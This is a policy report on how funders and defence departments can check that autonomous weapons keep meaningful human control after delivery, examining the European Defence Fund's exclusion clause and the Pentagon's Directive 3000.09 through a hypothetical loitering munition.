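# Verifying Meaningful Human Control in Funded Autonomous Systems After Delivery

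## What meaningful human control requires and what changes after delivery

Meaningful human control is the requirement that a person, with enough information, time and authority, decides or can stop what an autonomous system does. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and it still applies above all to choosing a target and applying force to it, which specialists call selection and engagement. Funders, buyers and regulators sometimes make such control a condition. The European Defence Fund, for example, excludes lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow for it. The condition is easiest to enforce early, while the funder still owes money and the engineers still have the prototype. Delivery is the point at which the funded work ends or the system passes to its user, and years of service follow.

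A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to strike. It can search a designated area for a set time, so the exact time and place of the strike are uncertain. Many current models reportedly need an operator's approval before they attack (Stop Killer Robots, *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, 2022). In a hypothetical model of this kind, the camera detects a truck, the software labels it a military vehicle, and an operator receives a picture and confirms or rejects the strike. A single software setting determines whether the drone waits for the answer. With the setting off, the drone attacks without approval, even though its airframe and warhead are unchanged.

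This model is hypothetical, but makers have hinted at something like it. According to a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2023), most describe the release of force as the operator's decision, yet some also allude to a technical capability to attack without human intervention. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* reported that, as of August 2026, nobody had confirmed a weapon that picks out and attacks people with no human in the process, although Ukraine's military believes that Russia flies attack drones that act on their own as they near the target.

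### Rival definitions

Article 36, a British campaign group, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013 with a policy paper on the United Kingdom's approach to autonomous weapons. The group's test had three parts. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The group has accepted "appropriate" or "necessary" in place of "meaningful" as names for much the same thing.

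Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security, came at the problem from the other end and asked what control looks like with weapons that soldiers already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and still has control in their view. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets or missiles while a person supervises and can switch them off, without pressing a button for each shot. From such cases they drew three components:

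- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

The requirement for meaningful human control is meant to exclude cases like that of a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time. Although a human fires the weapon, that person controls almost nothing.

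Horowitz and Scharre also wanted to exclude a stricter standard. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their reply is hard to fault on awareness but weaker on the power to abort, at least for a loitering munition, which may circle for a long time between launch and strike while people walk into the area below.

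Changes of that sort on the ground are a large part of the reason why Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, gave up on a single standard, though they were writing for ICRAC itself. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
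3. Software selects the target and a person must approve before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software does both, working from goals that someone set at the planning or activation stage.

Levels 1 and 2 are their default, and any level with less human control needs an exception that states have agreed on internationally. Approval alone (level 3) might be enough for targets that planners have already located, or on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. Supervision with a veto (level 4) might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. Level 5 counts as meaningful control only if the limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision still traces back to a person.

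These tests give different results for the munition. With the confirmation step on, it can meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard if the operator's screen shows enough to judge whether the strike is lawful. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme it is at level 3, and they treat loitering as a strong reason to require level 1 or 2, so over a town it fails even with the step on. With the step off, it drops to level 5. Yet a commander who sent it over an empty stretch of front, knowing what it would attack there, could arguably still claim to have made an informed, conscious decision in Horowitz and Scharre's sense. Whether the munition meets Article 36's requirement of "positive action" depends on whether the attack begins with the launch or with the dive. The Dutch government has defended a version of the commander's claim, that people exercise control when they plan the operation. Amoroso and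 Tamburrini accept this for known, fixed targets but not for targets that turn up after launch.

So a grant or contract that demands "meaningful human control" and stops there gives a later inspector no pass mark.

Some states prefer other terms to "meaningful human control" because a fixed standard could restrict missile defences that have worked for decades without controversy. The Pentagon's directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in 2018 the United States told other governments that no fixed, one-size-fits-all level suits every context. That same year, China called both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" rather general and asked for more detail. The disagreement over wording also reflects a legal dispute. Horowitz and Scharre describe two views without choosing between them. In the first, human control is a way to ensure that weapons can comply with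 the existing laws of war. In the second, it is an additional rule, so a weapon could meet every existing law and still be illegal. A government that holds the first view has little reason to adopt a new term.

No treaty yet defines meaningful human control, so whoever pays for, buys or regulates an autonomous system must write their own definition for now. By September 2026, more than 70 states backed a draft text as a basis for negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report from anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats deleted phrases requiring "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours of that month's expert talks. The convention's review conference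 ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### Control by design and control in use

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a treaty deal separately with control by design and control in use, terms they take from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research group. Control by design means that the makers have built the system so that a person can exercise control. Amoroso and Tamburrini say this requires an interface that gives operators understandable information about what the machine is processing, plus an explanation of why it proposes a given action. In 2019 they thought that weapons running on deep neural networks mostly could not offer either. Control in use means that a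 person actually exercises control when the system operates. Brazil told the UN expert group in 2019 that the legal obligations apply mainly to the use phase, "particularly to the decision to engage", and that use should remain the main reference.

The munition can pass a design review and later be used without meaningful human control. Suppose a review panel examines it before delivery. The screen shows a live picture and the software's grounds for labelling the truck, the reject button works every time, and the manual is clear, so the panel rightly approves it. A year later, a unit in the field turns off the confirmation step because the radio link keeps dropping. Or the unit leaves the step on, but one operator with eight drones in the air gets a prompt every few seconds and confirms them all. In that case the log shows a human approval for every strike, but the operator has become the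 person with the light bulb. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes this more likely.

Rubber-stamping is much harder to catch than a switched-off setting, because nothing in the drone has changed. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* adds fatigue, overload and interfaces that hide uncertainty to the operator's problems, and concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide where the system may fly, for how long and against what, and these limits can matter more than a last-second intervention. Human control therefore involves more than the confirm button, and inspectors have to examine mission orders and training records as well as the drone.

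### What can change after delivery

None of these failures needs bad faith. Systems in service change for ordinary reasons, and six kinds of change bear directly on human control.

- Software updates. A new recognition model makes different mistakes from the old one, and the operators' sense of when to distrust it goes out of date overnight. Just Security gives commanders the job of overseeing updates and testing deployed systems, with a fresh legal review, if necessary, where the alteration is substantial.
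- Settings. The confirmation step is the obvious one. How long the drone waits for an answer, and what it does if none comes, can matter as much. The SGR-A1, a South Korean robotic sentry on the border with the North, can reportedly run in a fully autonomous mode that nobody seems to have activated.
- Operating area. An approval step that sufficed over open desert may be far too little over a market town.
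- Number of systems per operator. Going from one drone to eight divides the attention behind each decision and leaves every component as it was.
- Training. Crews rotate, and the people who sat through the maker's course leave. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists poor training and an incomplete grasp of the system among the ways in which a controller loses control.
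- Owner. A buyer may resell the munition, give it to an ally or lose it to an enemy, and the new holder never signed the original condition.

Changes after delivery can also increase human control. An earlier version of the British Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, searching for targets by itself. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, this conflicted with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser. The resulting dual-mode missile allowed more human control than the original but kept the same name, so an inventory may not show what control a person has over it.

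### Means of checking, and four questions

Three established tools let an outsider look at a system after it has changed hands.

An audit right is a legal or contractual power to examine a recipient's records, accounts or systems. Its scope depends on the wording. A clause written for financial audits covers invoices and timesheets, but it would have to extend to configuration files and operating logs for auditors to check the munition's confirmation step. A contractual right also binds only the parties to the contract, so it may not apply to the drone's next owner.

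In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit the place where a system is made, stored or used and examine it directly. They can count munitions, match serial numbers and, if the host allows it, open the settings menu. They see only the system's state on that day, so a unit can turn the confirmation step back on the evening before the visit and off again the morning after.

End-use monitoring is how a state that has supplied arms checks, after delivery, that the recipient holds and uses them as promised. Even a fully successful check for theft or resale, though, may not show whether any operator made a decision.

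Whether a condition of human control still holds after delivery depends on the answers to four questions, which apply equally to research grants, arms sales and civilian AI laws.

1. Who may check, and for how long? The answer might be the funder, the exporting state, a regulator, the maker or nobody. A right that lapses before the munition first flies in combat is worth little for control in use, however wide its terms.

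2. What may they see? Design documents and test reports are the easiest things to share. Settings and update histories show more. Records of single engagements show most, and armed forces have the strongest motives to keep those secret.

3. Can what they see show human control? Here good access may still disappoint. A complete log of the munition's strikes could prove that someone pressed "confirm" each time. To tell a decision from a reflex, a checker would also want to know what was on the screen, how long the operator looked at it, how many other drones were waiting and whether that operator ever said no.

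4. What follows from a breach? A funder may be able to claw back a grant, a supplier to withhold the next update, an exporter to stop further sales, a court to punish someone. Each of these falls on a particular party, and it may be the wrong one: the company that took the money and delivered a sound design can be a long way from the unit that switched the confirmation step off.

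## The European Defence Fund: a grant condition after the last payment

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes in different countries to develop military technology together. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is €7.3 billion. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) created the fund. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses the projects and pays the grants. Most consortia need at least three organisations from three countries.

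European Defence Fund grants carry a condition on human control, but there has been little opportunity to see how it works on a finished weapon. The first projects started in early 2023, and none had finished by the time of the Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). For now, the legal texts are the best guide to what happens after delivery. They give the Commission substantial influence before it signs a grant, but almost no influence once an army has the weapon.

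### The wording of the exclusion

Article 10(6) of the regulation sets the condition, and recital 10 in the preamble explains it. The Fund may not support technology that international law prohibits. It also may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets. This second ban covers only strikes against humans, and the Fund may still support early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The Parliament had drafted a stricter version, but it was dropped in negotiations with governments.

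The word "possibility" makes this a test of control by design. The hypothetical loitering munition discussed earlier has software that waits for an operator's approval unless somebody switches that step off. On a literal reading, the Fund can pay for it, because a person can decide each strike when the step is on. Whether a unit later switches the step off does not affect eligibility.

Recital 10 ties human control to the moment of the strike, so on a stricter reading one could argue that a drone with an unattended mode lacks the possibility of meaningful human control whenever that mode is running, and that the Fund should refuse it. But a consortium's lawyers would surely point out that this reading makes the word "possibility" nearly redundant, because legislators could simply have required meaningful human control.

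The limit to strikes against humans is also hard to apply. A consortium might describe its munition as a weapon against vehicles, even though a truck usually has a driver. If the clause covers only weapons meant to hit people directly, the munition falls outside it. Covering any strike likely to kill someone would bring in nearly every armed drone. The wider reading fits a rule about lethal weapons better, and the limit still has a purpose because the Fund can pay for a system that shoots down unmanned aircraft without waiting for a person to decide.

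The allowance for defensive systems has a similar logic. An early-warning radar doesn't strike anything, and an interceptor aimed at an incoming missile has no human target and very little time to act. But software that lets one drone chase another could be reused, with a different recognition model, to chase a motorcyclist. The Commission would have been right to fund the software as a countermeasure, and nobody would need its permission to make the later change.

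The regulation does not define "meaningful", so applicants and reviewers can work from rival standards. Recital 10 leaves room for a better definition by making the eligibility of new defence products subject to developments in international law. If states agreed a treaty banning a class of autonomous weapons, the Fund would have to stop supporting that class without any change to its own rules. The ban would govern new grants but would give the Commission no new way to examine weapons it had already helped pay for.

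### Checks before the grant

Applicants first complete an ethics self-assessment of the issues their project raises. The Commission, helped by independent experts, uses it for an ethics screening, which it completes before signing anything. Projects that raise serious issues then get a fuller ethics assessment. If the Commission still wants to fund such a project, the grant agreement sets conditions for the sensitive work. The Commission rejects proposals it finds ethically unacceptable.

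For the munition, good reviewers would ask what the drone does when the radio link fails, who can switch off the confirmation step, and whether switching it off leaves a trace. The grant agreement could turn the answers into conditions. It might require the drone to break off if no approval arrives, or require a key from the maker before anyone can change the setting. Such conditions are worth more than a promise of responsible use because the engineers build them into something the army will later own. An army with access to the source code could still remove them, but it would have to do so deliberately.

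Reviewers work from an early description of the system, which is the review's weak point. The Commission publishes its calls in one year, selects projects in the next and usually signs the grants by the end of that year. At that stage the operator's screen may be only a drawing. Nobody can yet measure how long an operator needs to tell a military truck from a grocer's van on it, or how often a tired operator gets it wrong.

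The self-assessment also depends on candour, and a consortium with many competitors has little reason to volunteer that its drone could run unattended. The Fund received a record 612 proposals under its 2026 calls, for about €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). The number of proposals rose by 38% in 2025 and 49% in 2026, so it has roughly doubled in two years.

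Under the calls of 2021 to 2023, the Commission reportedly screened 142 proposals and sent six, about 4%, to the fuller ethics assessment. The low rate could equally result from lax screening or a sound process, because the Fund's 17 categories of work are spread over land, sea, air, space and cyber, and many projects may have nothing to do with choosing a target. The rate would be low if applicants filled in their forms honestly, but also if they played down autonomy. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many of the 142 proposals involved weapons that can pick their own targets, and how many of those were among the six.

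Under the original rules, the Commission kept responsibility for selecting projects, including the ethics steps. Only in substantiated cases could it delegate the running of a project to another body, such as OCCAR, through which several European governments manage joint arms programmes. Amendments adopted in 2026 make delegation easier. The same legal requirements for evaluating proposals and awarding grants apply whoever runs the process, but an inspector would have to look in more places for the full history of one weapon if more bodies managed projects.

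### Leverage during the project

While the project runs, the Commission has leverage because it still owes money. Member states that share the cost can appoint a project manager, and the Commission consults that manager on progress before it pays. If the grant agreement required the drone to break off when the link failed, this would be the time to demand a test.

The strength of the threat of non-payment depends on the phase. The Fund can cover all eligible costs before the prototype phase. It normally pays no more than 20% for the prototype itself, and up to 80% for later work such as testing. The Union is therefore usually a minority funder when engineers turn a concept into a working weapon. The Parliament and the Council explained that governments normally commit their own investment, start buying and settle who owns what during the prototype phase. A consortium that had to choose between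 a ministry's wish for an unattended mode and the Commission's objection to it would know that national governments were paying the larger share and would be ordering the weapons.

The Commission may also have little evidence to examine, because the security arrangements reportedly give it no default access to a project's documents and results. If so, it can have a contractual power to check compliance and still lack the file that would show whether the confirmation step works as promised. The Commission notes that confidential data on the defence sector's operations and performance make the Fund's effects hard to report. Its evaluation relies on the partnerships formed, the money pooled and the commitments to buy as early signs of progress. These measures are reasonable for an industrial programme, but they do not cover human control, and a project that produced a weapon without it could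 score well on all of them.

One of the 2026 amendments lets the Fund cover the cost of testing in Ukraine, which may improve the evidence. The Commission's first draft referred to testing "on the battlefield" and to third countries in general. Negotiators limited the provision to Ukraine and changed the phrase to "under realistic operational conditions", as the marked-up text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows. The costs must benefit the funded project, and the Ukrainian partner may only carry out testing.

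These tests could matter a great deal for human control. A laboratory demonstration shows that the reject button works, but a trial with jamming, bad weather and round-the-clock shifts could show whether operators press it when they should. A consortium could record how long each operator looked at the picture, how often the link dropped before an answer came, and who noticed a few deliberately planted false targets. This is likely as close as the Fund will get to examining control in use, and it happens while the EU can still withhold a payment.

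The same trial could also lead the consortium to remove the human operator. If jamming cuts the link in a third of the flights, an engineer will be tempted to let the drone finish the attack alone. The amendment doesn't require anyone to measure how operators behave, so whether the tests help will depend on what the grant agreement requires.

### What survives the last payment

Article 2(12) of the regulation excludes the production and use of weapons from the development work that the Fund supports. The Fund pays for the munition's design and prototype, and a government then pays a factory to make the copies that soldiers fire. A condition on the funded work therefore does not obviously apply to those copies, even if they are identical to the prototype.

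Under Article 23, the Union does not own the products or technologies from a development project, so it also cannot set terms for their use as an owner could. The same article leaves export policy to the member states. A government that wants to sell the munition abroad applies its own licensing rules, and the Fund's condition on human control does not apply to the exported munition.

Article 30 provides for audits of how the Union's money is used. The Commission's model grant agreement, the template for its contracts with recipients, also requires companies to follow ethics rules throughout the project and obtain any approvals they need before sensitive work begins. It allows the Commission to review whether they did the technical work properly. The usual limit for these audits and reviews is five years after the final payment.

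If the Commission finds a serious breach in that time, such as false information in the application or a breach of the ethics rules, it can reduce the grant and recover the difference. Some companies would feel that loss, but the Commission can recover no more than the grant, and only for what the recipients did while applying for the money and spending it. An army that changes a setting years later is not in breach, because it made no commitment to the Commission.

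### The 2026 amendments

The Council announced its final approval of the amendments on 9 October 2026, in *Simplification* (2026). The resulting act, Regulation (EU) 2026/2382, is dated 21 October and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November, according to *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Under the agreed text, it entered into force twenty days later, on 23 November. The rule on testing costs in Ukraine applies retroactively from 1 January 2025.

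Recipients of funding for a development project must notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of its results to a non-associated country outside the Union, or to an entity from one. The amendment limits this duty to three years after the final payment. If the transfer goes against the security and defence interests of the Union and its members, or against the Fund's objectives, the recipients must repay the support.

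This is the regulation's clearest obligation after payment, but its scope is limited. It covers ownership of results, such as designs, data and software rights, and selling 300 finished munitions to a foreign army would not obviously transfer any of those. It also applies only to transfers to countries that are not associated with the Fund. Norway was the only associated country at the time of the interim evaluation, but The Brussels Times reported in October 2026 that an agreement to associate Ukraine was about to enter into force. Once the agreement is in force, a company could sell the munition's targeting software to a Ukrainian firm without notifying the Commission under this rule.

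Another change addresses governments' complaint that member states that had helped pay for development projects did not have sufficient rights to see the results. The final preamble, which Europalov reproduces, acknowledges the problem. Under the agreed article, recipients and co-financing authorities must now negotiate access on fair and reasonable terms, but only so that national authorities can assess the results and judge whether they could be useful for defence planning.

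A ministry could use such access to examine how the confirmation step works, which the Commission cannot count on being able to do. But the access covers technology that a company brought into the project only if seeing it is strictly necessary to understand the results and the technology's owner agrees. This limit would apply to a recognition model that the company had trained before the grant, which may be the part most worth examining in a weapon that picks its own targets.

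Under the amendments, member states are also asked to make it easier to move defence products between them, for instance with general transfer licences, which cover many shipments at once. When licences are issued case by case, an official can ask what a weapon does and who will operate it. General licences provide fewer opportunities to ask. This may be a reasonable trade-off for getting equipment to allies quickly, but it removes one of the few opportunities after delivery for a government outside the buying country to look at the weapon.

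### A munition from 2028 to 2032

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. Three companies from three member states answer a 2024 call with a proposal for a loitering munition. Their self-assessment describes an operator who approves every strike. The Commission signs the grant at the end of 2025. The prototype costs €40 million. The Fund pays 20% (€8 million), and the companies' governments pay the rest. The Commission makes its last payment in June 2028.

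In 2030 one of those governments buys 500 of the munitions. By 2032 its army has found that jamming often cuts the link before the operator can answer, so it orders a software update, paid for from the national budget. The updated drone strikes whatever it classifies as a military vehicle, without waiting for confirmation.

| Date | What the Commission could learn | Who else could find out |
|---|---|---|
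| June 2028, last payment | How the confirmation step works, if the reports describe it and security rules let the Commission read them | The companies, the project manager and, if they have negotiated access, the co-financing ministries |
| 2030, purchase | Nothing from the sale itself | The buyer, through its acceptance tests and legal review |
| June 2031, notice period ends | Until this date, any planned transfer of the results to an owner in a non-associated country | The authority that licenses exports |
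| 2032, update | Nothing about the update, though it may still audit the grant | The ministry, its legal advisers, whoever wrote the software and the soldiers who use it |
| June 2033, usual limit for audits | After this date, nothing through a routine audit | The same people as in 2032 |

In 2032 the Commission still has the right to audit the grant. If an auditor visits the lead company that spring, she can check the accounts for 2026 to 2028 against the invoices and find everything in order. The update falls under a different contract with a different customer. Extending the audit period to ten years would not help here, because the records open to the auditor would still not cover the update.

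The co-financing governments are not much better off. Suppose one of them never bought the munition but negotiated access to the results in 2028. That access would cover the design as it stood at the end of the project, with the confirmation step in place, but not the army's own update.

Suppose somebody finds out, perhaps because a soldier talks to a newspaper. The Commission could check whether the companies had misled it. If emails from 2025 showed that they had planned the unattended mode and hidden it, the Commission could treat the application as false and try to recover money. The companies would answer that their drone always had a confirmation step, so human control was possible and the grant was lawful. They might well win. If the army came up with the change itself in 2032, the Commission would have no case. Even a complete victory for the Commission would cost the companies €8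 million and leave the 500 drones as they were.

The outcome would have been different if the army had sought EU money for the update. The Fund can support upgrades of existing products as well as new ones, so the project would have needed a new application, self-assessment and screening. An update meant to remove the operator's decision from strikes on crewed vehicles would be hard to reconcile with Article 10(6), at least on the wider reading of "strikes against humans". A ministry that foresaw this objection would avoid the screening by paying for the update itself.

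### The dispute over secrecy

People outside government can do little to fill the gap. ENAAT, a European network of campaigners against the arms trade, and Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona, object that secrecy keeps the public from checking how the Commission applies the Fund's ethics rules. The Commission replies that it must protect security and the companies' commercial interests.

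Under EU law on access to documents, the Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security or defence, and it does not have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing. Commercial interests have weaker protection, because an overriding public interest can outweigh them. In both cases the Commission should release any part of the document that the exception does not cover. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's courts or complain to the European Ombudsman.

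The Commission has the stronger argument on technical detail, because an adversary who knew how long the munition waits for an answer, or what it does when the link fails, would know how to defeat it. But much of what critics would need is far less sensitive. The Commission could publish how many of the screened proposals involved autonomous targeting, how it interprets "the possibility for meaningful human control", and what sort of conditions it has imposed. This would let outsiders judge whether six assessments out of 142 was a sensible number, without helping an adversary defeat a weapon.

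More openness would also have a limit, because the Commission's files concern applications and funded projects. If a journalist asked in 2032 for its documents on the munition's update, the Commission would probably answer, truthfully, that it had none.

### The case for national control

There is a serious argument that the Commission should stay out of decisions about how weapons are used. National governments and armed forces are the only buyers and users of what the Fund helps develop. They also control exports, write the rules of engagement and answer for what their soldiers do. The Fund's legal basis is the EU's powers over industry and research, while the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A government can withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so it gives civilian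 regulators no authority over them.

National authorities also have their own legal duty to review weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether any new weapon they develop or buy would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A defence ministry can have a lawyer, an engineer and a drone operator review the logs of last week's strikes together. The Commission would struggle to assemble either the people or the logs, and officials who had never seen the front might misread the logs.

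These arguments are persuasive about who should hold the records and do the detailed work, but less so as a reason to tell the Commission nothing. In the invented case, the ministry that would review the update had also ordered it, for a reason that every officer in the building understood. The reviewers might be scrupulous, but nobody outside the country could tell.

The regulation already contains a model for an intermediate duty. Before transferring ownership of a project's results to an entity in a non-associated country, recipients must notify the Commission, and they may have to repay the grant. Legislators could apply a similar duty to changes in how a funded weapon selects and engages targets. For some years after the last payment, companies would have to report any update they supplied that removed or weakened the operator's role in those decisions. The Commission would learn of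 these changes without seeing combat records.

Such a duty would cover the update if one of the three companies wrote it, but not if it came from the army itself or from a contractor that had never received a grant. Governments would also object that the report revealed a capability to too many people, and a classified channel would only partly meet that objection. The larger difficulty is that member states would have to vote for a rule that exposed their own choices.

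### The exclusion after 2027

The exclusion's future is uncertain. The proposed European Competitiveness Fund, part of the EU's next long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, includes a defence research programme and would repeal Regulation 2021/697. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that governments were still revising the defence section in spring 2026. Repeal would remove Article 10(6) for new grants, so the ban would continue for them only if legislators wrote it into the new law.

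The munition's grant, signed in 2025, would normally stay under the old rules. An application for EU funding for the 2032 update would come under the new ones. If the new rules contained no such exclusion, the Commission could no longer cite Article 10(6) to reject the application.

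## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive: reviews before and after fielding

The European Commission can no longer monitor a weapon once an army owns it. The United States Department of Defense funds, buys, uses and checks its own weapons, so it always keeps the right to inspect them. Its rules on human control are in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the most recent update dates from January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, but Congress didn't write it, and the department's leaders can rewrite it.

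### Whether the 2023 version still applies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. The memorandum did not suspend the existing rules, so the 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it.

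The memorandum also orders a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before. Democrats in Congress worry that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Parts of the memorandum give them some grounds. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. They must also make sure AI systems are controllable, which the memorandum defines as someone being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An army could meet that definition by noticing a bad strike and patching the software before the next one, which would fall well short of meaningful human control. But the definition covers all AI in national security, and the Pentagon may keep a stricter rule for weapons.

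### Human judgment instead of human control

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It leaves "appropriate" undefined. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Since the department may approve such weapons, the required judgment cannot mean a decision about each target. A commander can exercise it hours earlier, by choosing where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The directive is looser on this point than Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, which accepts full autonomy only within very tight limits of space and time.

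Other governments mix the two vocabularies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that one British policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight", while the doctrine around it refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. The choice of phrase probably matters less to an inspector than the detailed requirements, which are better in the directive than in the European regulation. A tester can check the directive's requirements that the operator's screen clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and that a weapon break off or ask the operator for more input if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

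### Which weapons need a senior review

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, generally do not. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The hypothetical loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous while its operator approves each truck, and autonomous if it may attack any military vehicle it finds.

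Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment (missile defences like the Patriot, whose accidents in 2003 happened with operators present, are of this kind);
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by striking equipment;
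- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment.

Equipment can have people inside it, so these exemptions have something of the same ambiguity as the European limit to "strikes against humans".

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons handles the munition's software setting fairly well. A drone with an official mode that skips the confirmation step needs senior review, however rarely anyone plans to use it. The weak point is the word "intended", because a drone whose software could attack alone might pass as semi-autonomous if its paperwork describes no such mode.

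The service that wants the weapon makes this classification, much as European applicants assess themselves. Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to require the service to document why an exemption applies. For advice on whether a weapon needs review, the service can also ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which brings together officials from the policy, legal, testing and military staffs.

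The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets to a headquarters could arguably be exempt because it is not a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

### Two reviews and a waiver

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon before development. They must verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the way the weapon picks targets accounts for risks to bystanders, that plans for realistic testing exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

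For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. Plans are no longer enough, and the service must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training allow people to exercise judgment. Tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The service also needs a process for monitoring later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Unlike European grant reviewers, these officials can ask for test results from the finished weapon.

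Fielding includes any operational use, even through fast-track programmes, so a military service can't avoid the review by calling its weapon a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to complete the waived reviews later. The duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it still apply, because the waiver clause covers only the senior reviews.

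### Changes that call for new testing

After a weapon passes its initial operational test, a trial under realistic conditions, later changes must go through appropriate testing to make sure critical safety features still work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, directs this testing.

For software, testers look for new operating states and new paths between them. Suppose the munition can be in four states, which are searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. As delivered, it can go from tracking to attacking only by first waiting for approval. Engineers can record this in a state transition matrix, a grid showing which state can follow which, with a 0 in the cell for tracking to attacking. If an update lets the munition go straight from tracking to attacking when the radio link is dead, the 0 becomes a 1. Under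 the directive, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Comparing the two grids is a good way to look for lost human control, because a tester can do it without relying on anyone's account of what the update was for. It can't detect rubber-stamping, because a drone whose operator approves everything still passes through the waiting state every time.

### Changes that call for a new review

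A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive lists five things that might change this much: the weapon's algorithms, its intended missions, operating environments and targets, and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. The new version then needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

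The directive sets no threshold for "substantially" and does not name the official who first decides whether an update meets it. Presumably the service that owns the weapon decides, since services submit weapons for review and the working group advises on request. The directive requires documentation for exemptions, but it does not require a service to record why it judged an update too small for review, and senior officials can't overrule that judgment if nobody reports it to them.

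Whether a new use of the drone needs another review depends largely on how broadly the original approval was worded. If the approval covers attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert, sending the drone over a market town clearly needs a new review. But a military service could argue that almost no new use needs one if the approval covers military vehicles in any conflict zone.

The six kinds of change that can weaken human control after delivery fare differently under these rules.

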